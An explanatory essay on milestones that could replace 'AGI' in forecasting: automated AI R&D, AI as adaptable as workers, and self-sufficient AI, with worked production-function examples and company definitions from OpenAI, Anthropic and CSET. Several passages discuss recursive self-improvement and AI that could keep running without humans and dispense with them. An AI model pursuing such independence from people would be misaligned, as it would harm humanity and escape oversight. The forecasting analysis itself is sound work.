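# Milestones that could replace "AGI" in forecasting: AI that builds AI, AI that can take over most jobs, and AI that no longer needs humans

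## Why some forecasters want to replace the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers are trying to build it, and forecasters have spent years estimating when it will arrive. By September 2026, industry leaders disagreed about whether it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature that same month, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

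They were arguing about modern AI models, which are programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and correcting the numbers a little after each mistake. Compute is the chip time needed to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal, for example by searching the web, running code or operating a computer.

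Researchers call AI's abilities jagged because AI can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

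### Five definitions and one system

The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg later popularised the term (Fortune, 2025), and its users never agreed on one meaning. In 2026, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, listed some of the competing definitions. Five of them differ on whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI.

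| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No |
| Google DeepMind | AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Depends on how one counts tasks |
| François Chollet | A system that efficiently acquires new skills outside its training data | In small game worlds, yes |
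| Demis Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have | No |
| Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel | Software that solves varied problems and runs itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings | Nobody has an agreed test |

The charter sets an economic bar. Much paid work is physical, and Astra falls short even on computer work. In addition to its AutomationBench score, it got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. OpenAI didn't publish human scores for comparison, so these results don't prove that people would do better, but a system that beats people at most paid work would probably score higher. Some readers set the charter's bar lower. The policy writer Dean Ball held that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, already met it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, arguing that the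 model could not, for example, run a vending machine profitably.

Whether a system counts as AGI under Google DeepMind's wording, which Google (2025) used to introduce a safety paper, depends on what "most cognitive tasks" covers. If most of those tasks are exam questions, Astra does very well, since it answers 96% of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond test. Language models do worse if the tasks are meant to cover basic mental faculties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which predates Astra, describes an attempt by 33 researchers to define AGI as the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and to measure it with a set of tests modelled on human psychology. They found that models were strong in knowledge-heavy areas but critically weak at storing long-term memories. DeepMind itself placed the leading language models at "Emerging AGI",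 the lowest level on its "Levels of AGI" scale.

Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, requires AGI to have *all* human cognitive capabilities, so a system with a single gap would not qualify. In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected the gaps to close soon. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has also put AGI two to three years away. Legg, at the same laboratory, sets a lower first threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a scale that starts with an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. New scientific theories and symphonies come later, under "full AGI".

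Astra comes closest to meeting Chollet's definition. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose test ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By November its successor, GPT-6.2, had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

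The foundation nevertheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, raises a different doubt, that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. Astra learns a new game in few moves, but only after training on far more text than any person could read, so whether it counts as "efficient" depends on whether that training is included.

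No accepted test can show whether an AI has the worries and feelings that Goertzel requires of AGI. Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, says that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. People who emphasize "general" can therefore say AGI arrived years ago, while those who emphasize "intelligence" can say it has not arrived yet.

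### Toner's argument

Toner grants that the term "AGI" was once useful. In the early 2000s, AI meant programs that each did one thing, such as reading postcodes, catching card fraud or filtering spam. Adding "general" distinguished these programs from a much more capable kind of AI. Every version of that more capable AI was remote, so it hardly mattered which one people had in mind. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that, from far enough away, might as well be a point.

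AI has improved unevenly, so it may meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If it had improved evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD, one system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them could have stayed harmless. Toner thinks the trouble began as early as November 2022 with ChatGPT, which was general in an obvious sense but below human level in most ways.

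Today's AI systems have met some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term no longer describes a single direction of progress. Toner imagines a conversation in which three people use the term and believe they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, including consciousness.

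*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. One forecaster may predict AGI in 2028 and another in 2040, even though both expect the same events in between.

One of the two main uses Toner finds for the term is to say that AI still has a long way to go. Speakers who mean this can say so directly, or they can use "superintelligence", meaning roughly AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. That word is fuzzy too, but Toner thinks superintelligence is still far enough away to serve as a reference point. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether it is that far away in every domain. After Astra's work on prime numbers, that doubt seems fair for mathematics, and "superintelligence"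 may become less useful as a term, as "AGI" did.

Other speakers want to predict a phase change, a shift after which trends that held before no longer guide forecasts. Toner advises them to name the event that they think will trigger the change, and to say why it would. There are four candidates:

- **Full automation of AI R&D**, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI more capable. If AI systems carried the whole research process, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds itself up and AI moves far beyond human ability.
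- **AI as adaptable as people.** It could learn new jobs as readily as the workers it displaced, so job losses might be massive and permanent.
- **Self-sufficient AI**, which could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Such AI would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could dispense with them.
- **AI with moral status**, whose arrival would bear on how people ought to treat AI.

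### What a useful milestone needs

Replacing "AGI" with several milestones helps little if the milestones are just as vague. People who disagree about AI should be able to look at the same facts and agree on whether a milestone has been reached. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions based on learning do better here than definitions based on performance. The speed at which a system adapts to a new task is a natural measure of learning, whereas checking that a system "can do most things" requires an endless and ill-defined set of tests.

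Even a good measure needs fixed test conditions. Suppose two forecasters had bet in the summer of 2026 on whether a model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by October. Astra's results could have supported either side, depending on the test software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily scores from different set-ups get compared. News coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the stricter set-up. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

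A milestone also needs a causal link to whatever the forecaster predicts. The "most cognitive tasks" milestone lacks one, because it doesn't imply mass unemployment or an intelligence explosion without further premises. Cotra prefers self-sufficient AI as a target because the link is direct. AI systems that killed every human before they could maintain their own power supply and chips would also cause their own failure. Stating the link gives critics a specific claim to dispute. According to the LessWrong reply, this is a benefit because a specific theory runs a greater risk of proving false.

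Lastly, a milestone is useful for forecasting only if there are signs that it is approaching, and these can come late. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later Astra scored 62.7% on the stricter set-up. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating humans from AI, but it did not. A forecaster who watches one score can go from seeing no signal to seeing the milestone reached within a few months, which is a reason to look for milestones with measurable stages along the way.

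### Objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of an AGI milestone as well as the term. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argue that no capability threshold brings a sudden change. They write that the atomic bomb was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate, and that AI has neither property. AI affects the economy only after firms have built products, retrained staff and reorganised, and after laws have adapted, which took decades with electricity and computing. In the meantime, workers move to tasks that machines do not yet do. Capability is also not the same as power, because people decide what an AI system may do without oversight.

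They give a more fundamental explanation than Toner of what is wrong with the definitions. People care about AGI for its effects on the world, but they have to define it by properties of a system, which are only loosely connected to those effects. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, for example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the model can determine that. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Benchmark definitions are easy to apply, but developers then build systems that beat the benchmark and may be of little use elsewhere.

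This argument applies to some of Toner's candidates more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to endorsing the milestone for AI research. They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, but they concede that they might be wrong and that recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors, which do the same in turn) could then cause discontinuities. They agree that the world needs early warning of it, and add that definitions of AGI miss it because AGI and recursive self-improvement could each come without the other. Their argument applies fully to a milestone about jobs. Astra's scores do not weaken it, because it concerns how fast firms and laws change. It applies only partly to self-sufficient AI, because Planned Obsolescence makes deployment part of the definition. AI that *could* run the power plants and chip factories does not count until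 it has the robots and infrastructure to do so. The drawback is that this milestone may come well after the capability behind it.

A milder objection is that a vague word is good enough. One reader told Toner that AGI might stay useful even if everyone interprets "general" a little differently, and Toner admits that the term is hard to get away from. Love and justice are vague terms too. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-star Goal of AI Research* that contested ideas are harmless unless people ignore the disagreement about them. A vague word does seem good enough for conversation, but it doesn't help anyone who has to forecast a date for AGI or base a policy on it. The objection also overlooks how AI companies gain from the vagueness. AI Snake Oil notes that they have promised AGI within a few years and have enormous incentives to declare that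 some near-future system is AGI.

Toner and Cotra also suggest the opposite approach of using vivid, unmistakable end states as milestones. Cotra complains that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over, and would rather describe the consequences that make a capability worth forecasting. Toner's examples include probes leaving for other stars at nearly the speed of light, and a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Toner prefers energy to economic statistics, which might not reflect even a huge transformation. People with opposing views would certainly agree on whether the energy milestone had been met, because at that rate output rises a thousandfold in three years. This makes it better than any definition of AGI for finding out whether two people really disagree about the future. But it is nearly worthless as a warning, because whatever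 set off the change will already have happened by the time energy output is growing that fast.

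## Defining a milestone by asking what happens if the people are removed

Ajeya Cotra has proposed milestones that would come much earlier than tenfold yearly growth in energy but are still fairly exact. They are based on imagining how far output in a sector of the economy would fall if every person were removed but the machines stayed, and how far it would fall if the machines were removed but the people stayed.

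### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Planned Obsolescence estimates that crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants, without modern machines. If people were removed instead, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and yields would fall by 100%. Cotra writes that removing humans would always have had this effect in every major sector. Machines have greatly raised what each farmer can produce since 1000 AD, but removing people would still end all production.

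A sector reaches adequacy when removing the people would no longer eliminate all output. Machines alone could then produce something, though the loss might still be catastrophic. The sector reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At that point, people may still do many important subtasks better than machines, but human labour as a whole matters less to output than the machines do. Farming has not reached either threshold.

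Supremacy is the point where removing the people would *raise* output. In chess, Cotra's example, anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would now do better with computers alone than with teams of people and computers. A team can still draw against a computer if the person lets the team's own computer choose every move, but then the person is "pure deadweight".

Cotra uses the same thought experiment to define full automation of AI R&D. The leading AI company's AI would meet the definition if the company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra places this milestone somewhat beyond parity. The definition doesn't require that the staff have actually left. In the Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, Cotra imagines researchers setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, for thousands of agents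 that run dozens of experiments on their own.

In those predictions, Cotra also said that progress would nearly stop if AI had to do all the research. Later in 2026, Cotra still expected the agents to get stuck within weeks, but added that this was "not entirely obvious". Other forecasters use similar tests. The AI Futures Project, for example, defines its "Automated Coder" with a parity test that covers only coding.

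### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

If farming without machines would lose over 90% of its output, it is tempting to conclude that people contribute the remaining 10% or less. That is wrong, because people and machines produce much of the output only by working together. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let H be the amount of human labour and M the amount of machine labour, and suppose that

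output = (0.5√H + 0.5√M)²

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the same form, with two equally weighted inputs, to describe how a worker's skills at two tasks combine into output. Raising each input to a power ρ gives an elasticity of 1/(1−ρ). A square root is a power of 0.5, so the elasticity here is 2. If human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine labour, a firm minimising its costs will raise its ratio of machine to human labour by about 2%.

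Multiplying out the formula shows where the output comes from:

output = 0.25H + 0.25M + 0.5√(HM)

People alone could produce the first term, machines alone could produce the second, and the third needs both. When H and M are both 1, total output is 1, with a quarter from people alone, a quarter from machines alone, and half from the two together. Removing the people eliminates their quarter and the joint half, so output falls by 75%. Removing the machines also cuts output by 75%. Because the losses are equal, the sector is at parity. They add up to 150% because each includes the joint half.

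If machine labour grows to 49 while human labour stays at 1, output rises to 16. People alone could produce 0.25 of that and machines alone 12.25, while the other 3.5 requires both. Removing the people would lower output by 3.75, or about 23%, and removing the machines would lower it by 15.75, or about 98%. If this sector were AI research, it would barely meet Cotra's definition of full automation.

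How far that definition lies beyond parity depends greatly on the elasticity. In every row of this table with an elasticity above 1, the sector reaches parity when H equals M.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss from removing people when H = M | Machine labour per unit of human labour at which that loss falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | No amount is enough |
| 1.5 | 88% | About 980 |
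| 2 | 75% | About 42 |
| 3 | 65% | About 10 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50% | 3 |

So "somewhat" beyond parity could mean three times as much machine labour or nearly a thousand times as much. In the last row the formula is a plain sum, which it becomes as ρ approaches 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows this for a similar function. None of the output then depends on combining human and machine labour, and only then do the two losses add up to exactly 100%.

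### Why more machines may not be enough

At an elasticity of 1, output is √(HM), which is zero when H is zero, however large M is. One person with 10,000 units of machine labour produces 100 times as much as one person with one unit, but the sector is no closer to adequacy. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2HM/(H + M), and one person's output can't exceed 2 however much machine labour is added. In both cases, removing the machines also reduces output to zero, so the sector never reaches parity either.

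Real farming is less symmetrical, since people can farm badly without machines but machines cannot farm without people. A model of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, fits this pattern better. It treats research as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. The tasks complement one another so strongly that progress stops if a share of them is left undone. If the machines disappeared, the researchers would take over their tasks and work more slowly. Research would stop without the researchers, even if the machines were a million times better than people at the tasks they could do.

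In this model AI reaches adequacy by learning the remaining essential tasks, and getting better at the others does not help. Learning them also changes the elasticity. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and compute keeps growing without limit. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if its price would rise without limit when the economy kept growing without more of it. Energy production and science are possible examples. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks. Even if output starts as a product of compute and human skill, as in √(HM), it ends up as a sum of the two. A person doing automated work then adds only as much output as the compute they save would produce. Restrepo says the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working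 today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do everything, so this is no evidence that it will. But it does show why an elasticity below 1 today doesn't rule out adequacy. Economists also lack a good estimate of this elasticity for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates are for traditional capital. They would be a poor guide in any case, because they are based on how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices, and may not hold when the number of workers falls to zero.

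### When people become a cost

No version of the CES formula allows supremacy, because adding human labour never lowers output in it. Restrepo's model doesn't allow it either, because people keep earning a wage as long as their work saves scarce compute. Removing people can raise output only if their presence lowers it in some way that these formulas leave out. Cotra mentions the overhead of dealing with people and the food they need.

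The slowdown caused by involving people need not be large. Take the sector with 49 units of machine labour and suppose that waiting for human decisions slows the whole operation by a quarter. Output falls from 16 to 12, less than the 12.25 the machines would produce alone. With 10,000 units of machine labour, a slowdown of just 2% would be enough for the machines to produce more alone. A heavily automated sector could therefore reach supremacy while its people still had useful skills.

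Experiments suggest that involving people can make results worse. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies, whose tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI, but worsened results when the AI was better.

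*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, gives a mathematical reason why combining judgements is risky. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions by two or more forecasters whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for combining their forecasts will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster. The theorem doesn't show that teams usually do badly, and a company could avoid much of the damage by giving people only the tasks they do better than AI.

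Even chess is less simple than Cotra suggests. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes how its author prepared a new twelfth move, "human inspired and computer confirmed", for a game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. Computers had overlooked the move's strength because a shallow search suggested that it lost a piece. But both players could use computers, so the game doesn't show that a person with a computer would beat a computer alone. And since Cotra counts wins per dollar, the hours a person spends preparing an opening would count against the team.

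### What AI could do and what people use it for

The thought experiment leaves open whether the remaining AI may take over work it was not doing before. If it may not, the loss measures deployment, meaning how much of the work people have already handed over. If the AI can take on new work, the loss also reflects what it is capable of doing. In Cotra's version for AI research, giant teams of agents replace the missing staff, so the agents can try tasks they have never done, such as designing an experiment.

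The difference may be small for research on a computer, because a company can reassign its agents by giving them new instructions. It is much larger for physical work, where the AI would also need robots.

| Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AGI in Restrepo's model | Capability alone, however much compute each task takes |
| Cotra's thresholds for AI research, and the 25% definition | Capability, given the AI systems and chips available at the time |
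| Cotra's thresholds for farming or chip-making | Capability, and the robots and equipment already in place |
| Self-sufficient AI | Capability, and deployment across everything needed to make and run AI |

AI can be capable of a task years before it is widely used for it. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if a dollar spent on the machine achieves at least as much as a dollar spent on a person, so a machine might be able to do every task and still not be used for many of them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. When he visited them, he found that they worked well. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering and human upkeep than their thin profit margins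 could easily support.

Cotra expects a shorter delay in the AI industry because AI companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the capability existed. Cotra therefore calls it "a feature rather than a bug" that the self-sufficient AI milestone depends on deployment. Someone who agrees about the capability but expects adoption to take decades disagrees with Cotra about what will happen, and a definition based on capability alone would hide that disagreement.

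### Nobody runs the experiment

No AI company is going to remove all its researchers as a test. An outage of an AI service briefly shows a company what working without AI is like, but no comparable event removes all the people. Ordinary studies of automation don't show what would happen either. According to *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, most of them take a short-run view, in which tasks and skills stay fixed. A company could run a smaller trial by giving agents some of its chips, forbidding human help for six months, and comparing their progress with that of a human-led team. The agents would have an advantage if they could read the human team's results.

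Cotra accepts that without such trials, AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Tens of thousands of agents writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code" might advance AI research a little over several years, but nobody would pay for that while human researchers did so much better. Cotra expects a similarly ambiguous period before self-sufficient AI, with people still doing odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody sure how replaceable they are. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra proposes tracking progress through such a period by asking how many people would have to stay and how much expertise they would need.

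Cotra also calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary". In the worked example, with one unit of human labour, the loss from removing people falls to 50% at about 6 units of machine labour, to 25% at about 42, and to 10% at about 342. If machine labour grew tenfold each year, getting from one threshold to the next would take less than a year, so the choice would hardly matter. If it only doubled each year, each step would take about three years. Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

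A bigger problem may be that only the leading company loses its staff. Researchers at rival companies and universities would keep publishing, and the leading company's AI could copy their ideas. That company might then meet the 25% definition even though AI research as a whole still depended on people. A test that removed every AI researcher in the world would be much harder to pass.

The result also depends on how long one waits before measuring it. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Chip production would stop at first, even with billions of capable people left to take over. A test that gives AI no time to learn would therefore penalise it for lacking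 experience as well as ability. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this unwritten knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error.

Measuring too soon after the people leave can also overstate what the AI can do without them. A solar farm would keep generating electricity for months after its last technician left, until enough parts had failed. Likewise, a research company's agents might spend several productive weeks finishing experiments that people had planned before getting stuck. The 25% definition doesn't specify when to measure the slowdown. Measuring it over the second year after the staff left, for example, would leave time for the old plans to run out and for the AI to learn the jobs the staff had done.

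## What counts as AI that builds AI

Cotra's 25% test removes all of an AI company's technical staff at once. Their work varies widely, and AI is much better at some parts of it than others. Someone who says AI now "builds AI" may mean only that it writes most of the code.

### The tasks that make up AI research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to discuss automating AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings, including a "ladder" of four kinds of task, ordered roughly by how hard they seem to automate.

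| Kind of task | What it includes | Benchmarks CSET knew of in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, making it run faster, managing clusters of chips, designing chips | Several |
| Running experiments | Setting them up, gathering data, analysing it | A few |
| Proposing ideas | Suggesting experiments and working out what the results mean | None |
| Setting direction | Choosing goals and priorities, coordinating a whole research programme | None |

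Roughly speaking, research engineers do the engineering and run experiments, while research scientists propose ideas and set direction. These tasks are only loosely in order of difficulty, since designing a large software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment.

During 2026, models began to approach the maximum scores on tests of engineering and experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from single-digit scores to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix bugs in real software. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, rose similarly in fifteen months.

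Tests of AI's ability to propose ideas are new. In September, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes it up. It also used a test of conceptual argument and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest in AI research (METR, 2026).

Anthropic has tried to test research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had actually done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments,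 where the researcher's next step had been a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

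None of these tests requires a model to decide what a laboratory should work on. CSET suggested testing models by having them run entire research campaigns, but a realistic test would need a company's codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep those private, and models may have seen any public substitute during training. Forecasters may therefore have little evidence of whether AI can do this last kind of task until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, CSET suggested measuring how long AI takes to progress from each kind of task to the next.

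### From any AI help to self-improving AI

CSET's definition of "automated AI R&D" is the weakest in use because it counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research. AI has already passed this milestone, since developers use language models to filter training data and grade answers on a huge scale, though people may still be doing nearly all the other work. CSET chose the broad definition so that it could discuss degrees of automation, and it reserves "full automation" for AI that drives the entire process.

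In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

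Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give. OpenAI's data show that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but a system that needed help every ten minutes would be too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as a layer of agents that carry out bounded tasks in parallel while people decide what needs doing.

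An AI counts as an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this "full automation of coding", but that description is stronger than the test, because a company could have an Automated Coder and still badly want its engineers. The test is a form of parity, and in the previous section's worked example, a sector at parity still lost 75% of its output when the people left.

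An Automated Coder also doesn't need research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. The AI Futures Project therefore has a later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose better taste speeds up research further once coding is automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not model taste and coding as separate skills. It acknowledges that its model can't predict how fast progress would be once AI had superhuman taste.

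OpenAI has described its 2028 researcher less exactly than its intern. The company says the researcher would "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning (the method behind today's models) and alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend). Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the researcher could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but how much less is still open. If OpenAI announced in March 2028 that it had succeeded, critics would have no agreed test for disputing the claim.

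Under full automation, the research can proceed without people. They might still raise money, hire staff, rent chips and manage offices, which CSET counts as necessary to an AI company but outside core AI R&D.

Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This differs from full automation, which concerns only who does the research at a given time, not what the research produces. If AI did all the work at a company but each new model was no better at research than the last, the company would have full automation without a self-reinforcing loop. Anthropic expects that if such a loop started, people would mostly move to overseeing and verifying the AI's work.

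Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), another of the AI Futures Project's milestones, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It doesn't fit in this order because those tasks include ones that have nothing to do with AI research, such as designing an engine. Some people at CSET's workshop found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would have such broad abilities. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field. If the second group is right, full automation of AI R&D could come well before TED-AI.

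The definitions also differ on whether AI has to make the chips.

| Definition | What people still do | Does it cover chips? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's automated AI R&D | Anywhere from nearly everything to nothing | Yes, both design and manufacture |
| OpenAI's research intern | Choose, define and steer the tasks | No |
| Automated Coder | Choose experiments, judge results, perhaps write some code | No |
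| OpenAI's automated researcher | Supervise | Not mentioned |
| Full automation, as Cotra measures it | Nothing that much affects the pace of research | Only work done by the AI company's own staff |
| Anthropic's recursive self-improvement | Oversee and verify | No, chips are an input |
| TED-AI | Physical work | Design, but not the manual part of manufacture |

CSET counts "designing and manufacturing improved hardware" as AI R&D whenever it makes AI better. Read literally, its definition of full automation would require AI to run much of the chip industry, which is close to the self-sufficient AI discussed later. Most other definitions cover only work that people do at a computer inside one company. Anthropic's loop, for example, runs "given enough compute", so somebody else has to supply the chips. A forecaster who expects full automation within a few years almost certainly means automating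 software work, and should specify that in the forecast.

### When a definition has to trigger something

A loose definition does limited harm in a forecast, but it does more once a company or government has promised to act when AI reaches the milestone. Anthropic notes that a credible pause in AI development would require specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI R&D. The company meets it if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2.

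Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI help, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Because improvements multiply, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, which would become 81-fold at double the rate.

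In this example, if compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, equal to three years of progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3). If compute grew ninefold instead, a ninefold gain in algorithms would be enough, but much of the doubling would come from buying more chips. Anthropic requires only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

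In February 2026 Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of past progress into one. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, readers could take that to mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company said it meant the rate of improvement. The difference is large, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips, so AI may not improve twice as fast.

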